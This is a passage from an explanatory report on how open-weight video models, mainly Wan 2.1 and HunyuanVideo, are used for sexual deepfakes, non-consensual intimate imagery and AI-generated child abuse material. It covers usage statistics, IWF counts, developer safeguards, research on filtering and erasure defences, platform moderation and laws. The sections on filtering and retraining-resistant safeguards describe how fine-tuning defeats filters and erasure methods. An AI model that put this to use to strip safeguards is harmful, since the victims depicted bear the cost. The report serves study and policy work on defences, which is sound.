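A low ratio can also mislead. HunyuanVideo's ratio for models is only 0.67, but it accounts for 15.85% of the sexual models, more than any other family except Wan. The ratio helps show whether something about a model attracts sexual use, but a model's share of the sexual content is a better guide to how much harm it contributes to.

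Mochi 1 is the clearest exception among the four releases, with 0.05 on both of its measures. Its lack of an image-to-video version and the memory it needs are plausible reasons, but nobody has tested either. The licence can't explain the difference, since Wan has the same permissive one. Part of the gap may come from the counting method, because Kamachee and colleagues searched by name. Mochi is also a Japanese rice cake, so unrelated results may have inflated the model's share of non-sexual hits.

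### From sexual content to NCII

None of these figures measures NCII. Much AI pornography shows invented adults, and some shows people who agreed to it. For legal and ethical reasons, Kamachee and colleagues did not seek out or view NCII. They assumed instead that people use the same models for NCII as for sexual content in general. They acknowledged that cartoon pornography could distort the comparison, but saw no sign that any of the ten families specialised in it.

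A study by Cui and colleagues supports that assumption for Wan. It covers 8,203 videos from a forum where people request sexual imagery of real individuals. Detection software attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo. Wan's share was higher for videos of private individuals (70.7%) than for those of celebrities (61.0%).

The software examined five frames from each video and attributed the video to the model it identified most often. It can make mistakes, and the figure for Wan does not separate version 2.1 from later versions. However, the clip lengths offer some independent support. Most clips lasted between 5.06 and 8.06 seconds, and Wan 2.1 produces 5.06-second clips at its default settings of 81 frames and 16 frames per second.

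Cui and colleagues inspected only 200 of the videos, found that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content, and counted the whole collection as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The sample confirms that the videos were sexual and synthetic, but the evidence that they show real people comes mostly from the forum's purpose.

The data show that by early 2026 an open model had become the main tool in at least one active community of abusers. They cover only one forum over six weeks and include no comparison group of ordinary videos, so they cannot show that Wan is used for NCII more than its general popularity would predict. In 404 Media's earlier investigation, commercial services were the main source, but that investigation looked at different communities, so the difference is weak evidence of a change over time.

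### Videos of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and works to have it removed, counts AI-generated videos separately. Its analysts found 13 in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). The IWF described this as a rise of 26,362%. The percentage is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small, but the raw numbers are still alarming. IWF (2026) later put the 2025 count at 3,443.

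The IWF found 1,286 videos in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same months of 2024, The Japan Times reported. It placed 78% of the 1,286 in the most severe legal category. Analysts found more videos in the second half of 2025 than in the first. Many of the year's videos showed real children whom analysts could recognise, including victims of earlier abuse.

*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026) reports that the IWF's total for AI-generated images and videos rose by only 14% in 2025, to 8,029. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all stills, and roughly 4,600 stills in 2025. Video therefore accounts for the whole increase, while the number of stills fell by about a third.

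The number of AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse has since risen again. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reported that the IWF identified 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and that girls appeared in 98% of those for which it recorded age and gender. These figures cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), so they do not show whether the number of videos kept growing. All of the counts also depend on what analysts look for and find.

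The IWF did not attribute the videos to any particular model in its January announcement. The timing is consistent with the use of HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.1, which came out just before or during the months when the count jumped. But commercial video generators with weak safeguards were spreading in the same period, and the IWF's totals don't show how many videos came from open-weight models and how many from commercial ones.

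## Whether safeguards, platforms and laws could have limited the harm

Kamachee and colleagues hold companies partly responsible for this abuse. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A few open-weight models account for most of the misuse.
2. The developers of those models reported few safeguards.
3. Safeguards make misuse harder, although skilled users can get around them.
4. Developers who release capable video models without safeguards therefore foreseeably contribute to harm they could have reduced.

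They reach a similar conclusion about distribution platforms that fail to look for and remove models built for NCII or CSAM. The usage counts and forum data support the first premise, most clearly for Wan, but the claims about safeguards are harder to establish.

### What the developers reported

Kamachee and colleagues looked for five precautions in the documents for ten model families: filtering sexual content out of the training data, training the finished model to suppress it, testing whether the model can produce it, releasing the model in stages, and prohibiting non-consensual intimate imagery in the licence. None of the documents mentions suppression or a staged release. Only the report on Nvidia's Cosmos family describes testing for sexual content. The researchers also wrote to the developers, but only CogVideoX's replied. They said they had done some filtering and testing but gave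 no details.

By the same count, five of the ten licences prohibit NCII. That figure is debatable because it includes HunyuanVideo's licence but not LTX-Video's, although their original terms are very similar on this point.

Alibaba's report on Wan has one sentence about filtering sexual content, which says that the team scored all the training data for such content and filtered the data, but does not say how strictly. Such a filter does not stop the video model from learning the faces of celebrities, whom Alibaba had trained its captioning model to recognise. An adapter can then add the sexual content later.

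A company may filter its data without writing about it, and Kamachee and colleagues read only English-language documents, although several of the developers are Chinese. More importantly, almost all of the ten developers reported almost nothing about safeguards, so the lack of reported safeguards can't explain why people use Wan so much for sexual content and Mochi 1 so little. Wan is also one of only two model families whose developers reported any filtering.

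No developer reported testing how its model behaves after someone fine-tunes it for abuse, the most important test for open weights. For CSAM, developers have a partial excuse, because such a test could itself be a crime. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) found no exemption for testers in US law. England and Wales passed one in 2026, but it is not yet in operation. That legal risk does not explain why no developer reported testing for sexual imagery of fictional adults.

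### What filtering did to Stable Diffusion

The main real-world evidence that filtering works comes from Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained version 1 on web data that included pornography, then removed adult content for version 2, released in November 2022. The technical report for the next version, SDXL, does not discuss such filtering. Kamachee and colleagues counted the sexual models that Civitai lists for each version and compared them with the other models. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

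| Version | Sexual models | Ratio of sexual to other models | Other models (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Version 1 has about 199 times as many sexual models as version 2, and about 81 times as many other models. The ratio of sexual models to other models is therefore only about 2.5 times lower for version 2, so most of the gap in sexual models is due to version 2 being less popular overall.

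The data fit anything from a modest to a very large effect of filtering on version 2's popularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that version 2 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". If that is right, the filter caused the whole 199-fold drop. But another user complained that the model was also poor at celebrities and artists, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in its design may have played a part.

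If the reply is correct, a developer that filters voluntarily when its competitors don't will lose the hobbyists who write the tools and adapters that make an open model popular. Kamachee and colleagues infer from the return of sexual use that Stability AI went back to training on sexual content for SDXL. Abusers could also keep using version 1. The figure of 186 is therefore weak evidence of how much abuse the filter prevented. The episode is a better argument for a rule that binds all developers than for asking each one to be responsible.

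Controlled experiments give a less flattering picture of filtering. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image model several times and changed only the training data. They then gave each version 9,000 prompts designed to elicit unsafe images and 1,000 harmless ones. With the original data, of which 1.2% was unsafe, 20.6% of the outputs were unsafe. Removing all the flagged images lowered this to 16.6%. Raising their share to 9.6% increased it to 26.4%. ("Unsafe" here includes violence and weapons as well as sexual content.)

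Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. But further training on entirely safe pictures raised the filtered model's unsafe rate by 8.7 percentage points, about twice as much as filtering had lowered it.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, asked how much work a filter makes for an attacker. They call a model secure if

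t₁ + t₂·Q ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ the time to generate and check one image, Q the number of attempts needed, and t_max some very long period, such as 20 years. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At r = 0.2, for example, 11 attempts give a 90% chance. The developer of a closed model can aim for a huge Q. With open weights, users can adapt the model until Q is small again, so the developer has to make t₁ huge: adapting the model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch.

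Creţu and colleagues tested filtering by removing pictures of children from the training data, using images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery. The best detector missed 6% of the children. The filtered model produced the stand-in within 12 prompts with high probability, and after a little further training it needed about as few prompts as an unfiltered model. Even a perfect filter did not protect against fine-tuning. They conclude that current filters of this kind give "no protection to open-weight models".

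This does not fully refute the third premise, because most people who want to abuse a classmate's photograph can't adapt a model themselves and have to download one that someone else has adapted. How much a filter protects people therefore depends on whether distribution platforms allow adapted versions.

### Safeguards that resist retraining

Developers could also try to make the adaptation itself harder. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, did this with an older image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their training alternates between ordinary pictures, on which the model learns as usual, and explicit ones, on which it minimises

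L = −E‖ε̂ − ε‖² + β·N

Here ε is the noise mixed into the picture and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it. The minus sign makes training increase the error in this estimate. N measures how far the network's internal activations are from random noise, and β sets the weight of this second term. The term is needed because a model can produce bad outputs while still containing the knowledge internally, where fine-tuning can recover it.

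The protected model still produced noisy or failed images after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit material, and it could still learn harmless subjects. A model treated with an ordinary erasure method quickly began producing explicit images again. However, the tests stopped at 2,500 steps, the explicit dataset contained only 40 pictures, divided between defence and attack, and the method handles one concept at a time. When Abdalla and colleagues used it to protect a painter's style instead, it blocked imitation completely for only about 600 steps. A determined group could use far more data and train for much longer.

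This result appeared in July 2025, months after the release of all four video models. Abdalla and colleagues found that an earlier method, from 2024, badly damaged the model's ability to learn anything else. It would be unfair to blame Genmo or Alibaba for leaving out a defence that hardly worked yet, but they could have used filtering, testing and a staged release.

*FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) removed 16 concepts, including nudity, from the smaller Wan 2.1 model. A classifier's recognition rate for the erased objects fell from 77.8% to 4.9%, and the model's VBench score stayed within 0.9% of the original. The paper also erased 30 celebrities and tested the method on the larger Wan model and on HunyuanVideo 1.5. Video needs its own methods because an erased concept can reappear in a few frames in the middle of a clip, and averaging over the whole clip hides this. Li and colleagues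 therefore penalise the worst frames during training.

FADE has a weakness as protection for open weights, because someone with a copy of the model could detach the separate adapters that do most of the erasing. FADE also edits some of the model's own weights, but that edit alone leaves the concepts largely visible. The technique in *Pulling The REINS* (2026) steers a video model's internal representations without retraining it. It is better suited to hosted services, because a home user can leave the steering out. Erasing celebrities also does little to protect a private person when someone uses their photograph as the first frame.

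A tool that protects the photograph itself would help her more. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, trained an image model to garble any picture that its owner had treated with a protective tool before posting it. An attacker could undo this in one pass over a small set of images unless the model was also trained to resist removal. With that extra training, the protection survived all 20 passes the researchers tried, but the model reproduced ordinary pictures less faithfully. They tested the method on paintings and describe the result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

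### What open release adds

Open weights spread control over an important technology beyond a few companies and let outsiders study safety, benefits that Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge. Li and colleagues, for example, could try to remove Wan's ability to generate nudity only because Alibaba had published the model's weights.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open weights by their marginal risk, which is the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models and older tools, given existing defences. By that test, the existence of sexual deepfakes made with Wan is not enough to condemn its release. Face-swapping software and Stable Video Diffusion were already available, and commercial video services were at first the larger source of non-consensual videos.

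Still, open video models did add to the harm. By early 2026, users of at least one abusive forum were making most of their videos with Wan. The marginal harm is probably substantial, but it can't be quantified because nobody knows how many of those videos they would have made with other tools. The test can also miss harm that builds up across releases when companies apply it to one release at a time. Each developer can say that its model is only slightly better than the last one, even if the combined effect of many such releases is large.

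Nobody can recall a published model, but Kamachee and colleagues think safeguarding the next one is still worthwhile, because many perpetrators are unskilled teenagers and small obstacles put such people off. They compare this with online piracy, where Smith (2023) concluded that removing links to pirated works from search results increases legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is reasonable, but it better supports removing models from distribution platforms, which also makes existing copies harder to find. It is weaker evidence for adding safeguards to a new model while people can still download Wan. Those safeguards would matter mainly later, once the unprotected models look dated.

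Keeping a model closed does not guarantee safety either. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, deliberately allowed sexual content in its video generator, Grok Imagine. From late December 2025, people used Grok's image editor on a large scale to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images in an hour, which the researcher Genevieve Oh measured on 8 January 2026. The social network X, where much of this happened, then restricted some of the images. The restrictions were late and incomplete, but a company that runs its own model can change it for everyone at once.

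### Civitai and Hugging Face

In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. New regulations and pressure from payment processors both contributed to the ban. 404 Media called it a major blow to the trade in non-consensual pornography.

Users then organised to save the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, whose content policy prohibits sexual content made without consent. According to the 404 Media reporting that Kamachee and colleagues cite, some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests.

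The ban applied to people who uploaded to Civitai and did not affect copies already downloaded. It also did little to protect private individuals, because image-to-video generation does not need a likeness adapter. Platforms would help them more by removing the models that supply the sexual content, but those models also have lawful uses.

Platforms could do more to find the worst models. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for names containing words often associated with abuse and got over 29,000 results. This overstates the problem because some of the words are ordinary. Testing every suspicious model by generating images would be slow and could create illegal material. Mai and colleagues describe an alternative for adapters specialised in CSAM, in which software feeds random noise through the model and classifies the internal activations without producing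 a picture. This method recognises a category of content, so if a woman suspects that a model targets her, the platform still has no reliable way to check without generating more images of her.

### What the laws reach

Most of the new laws regulate images or finished apps, and few clearly reach a general-purpose model like Wan.

| Law | Whom it binds | Whether it reaches published weights |
|---|---|---|
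| TAKE IT DOWN Act, US | Users who distribute NCII; platforms that host it | No |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Users who create or distribute illegal deepfakes; providers and developers of image generators | Possibly, including general-purpose models |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Whoever controls a site, app or program that undresses people in pictures | Probably not, if using them takes real skill |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026, England and Wales | People who make or supply generators intended for NCII or CSAM | Specialised models, probably; general-purpose ones, no |
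| EU ban on nudification apps | Companies that offer such systems; professional users | Apps built on them, yes; weights alone, doubtful |

Mai and colleagues note that the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to distribute NCII but not to create or possess it. The Act also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) began enforcing that duty on 19 May 2026, after writing to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit and X but not Civitai or Hugging Face. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) puts the maximum civil fine at $53,088 per violation.

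Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the Act covers sites and apps that provide a forum for user-generated content, which would plausibly include Civitai's image galleries. But a model file is not an intimate image. The victim also has to tell the platform where the image is, which she can't do if she has never heard of it.

The Arkansas legislature's *HB1529* (2025) lets the state's Attorney General sue the provider or developer of a prompt-based image generator that produced an illegal deepfake, if it lacked "reasonable safeguards". The governor signed the bill as Act 827 on 17 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill establishing criminal and civil penalties*. As written, the law could apply to the developer of an open model. A court would have to decide whether a safeguard that users can remove is reasonable, and whether to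 hold the original developer or the person who made the sexual adapter responsible. A judgment against a company in China could also be hard to collect.

The EU ban on nudification apps and AI-generated CSAM has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The AI Act's prohibitions cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it, with no exemption for open-source software. But the Act treats a model as a component of a system, so a company that sells an undressing app built on Wan is a much clearer target than Alibaba. A platform that only stores other people's models is not an obvious target either, and the Act generally does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

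England and Wales come closest to outlawing the specialised models themselves. The 2026 Act covers tools made with the intention of producing NCII or CSAM, so it excludes general-purpose video models, however well they can produce such material. Intent may be hard to prove when police find a model on a computer without any prompts or pictures. Mai and colleagues also point out that an abuser can combine components that are each harmless on their own, which leaves no single generator for the law to ban.

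Prosecutors might try to treat a model's weights as images. Guidance in Britain and the United States already treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image, so storing pictures in a zip file does not evade the law. Unlike a zip file, which contains particular pictures, a model's weights encode a function learned from its training data. The research that Mai and colleagues review suggests that exact recovery of training images is rare. One test found 109 near-copies among 350,000 of the most duplicated training images. Small adapters trained on a few pictures may retain more of them, so the argument is more likely to succeed against an adapter trained on pictures of one victim than against the model it runs on.
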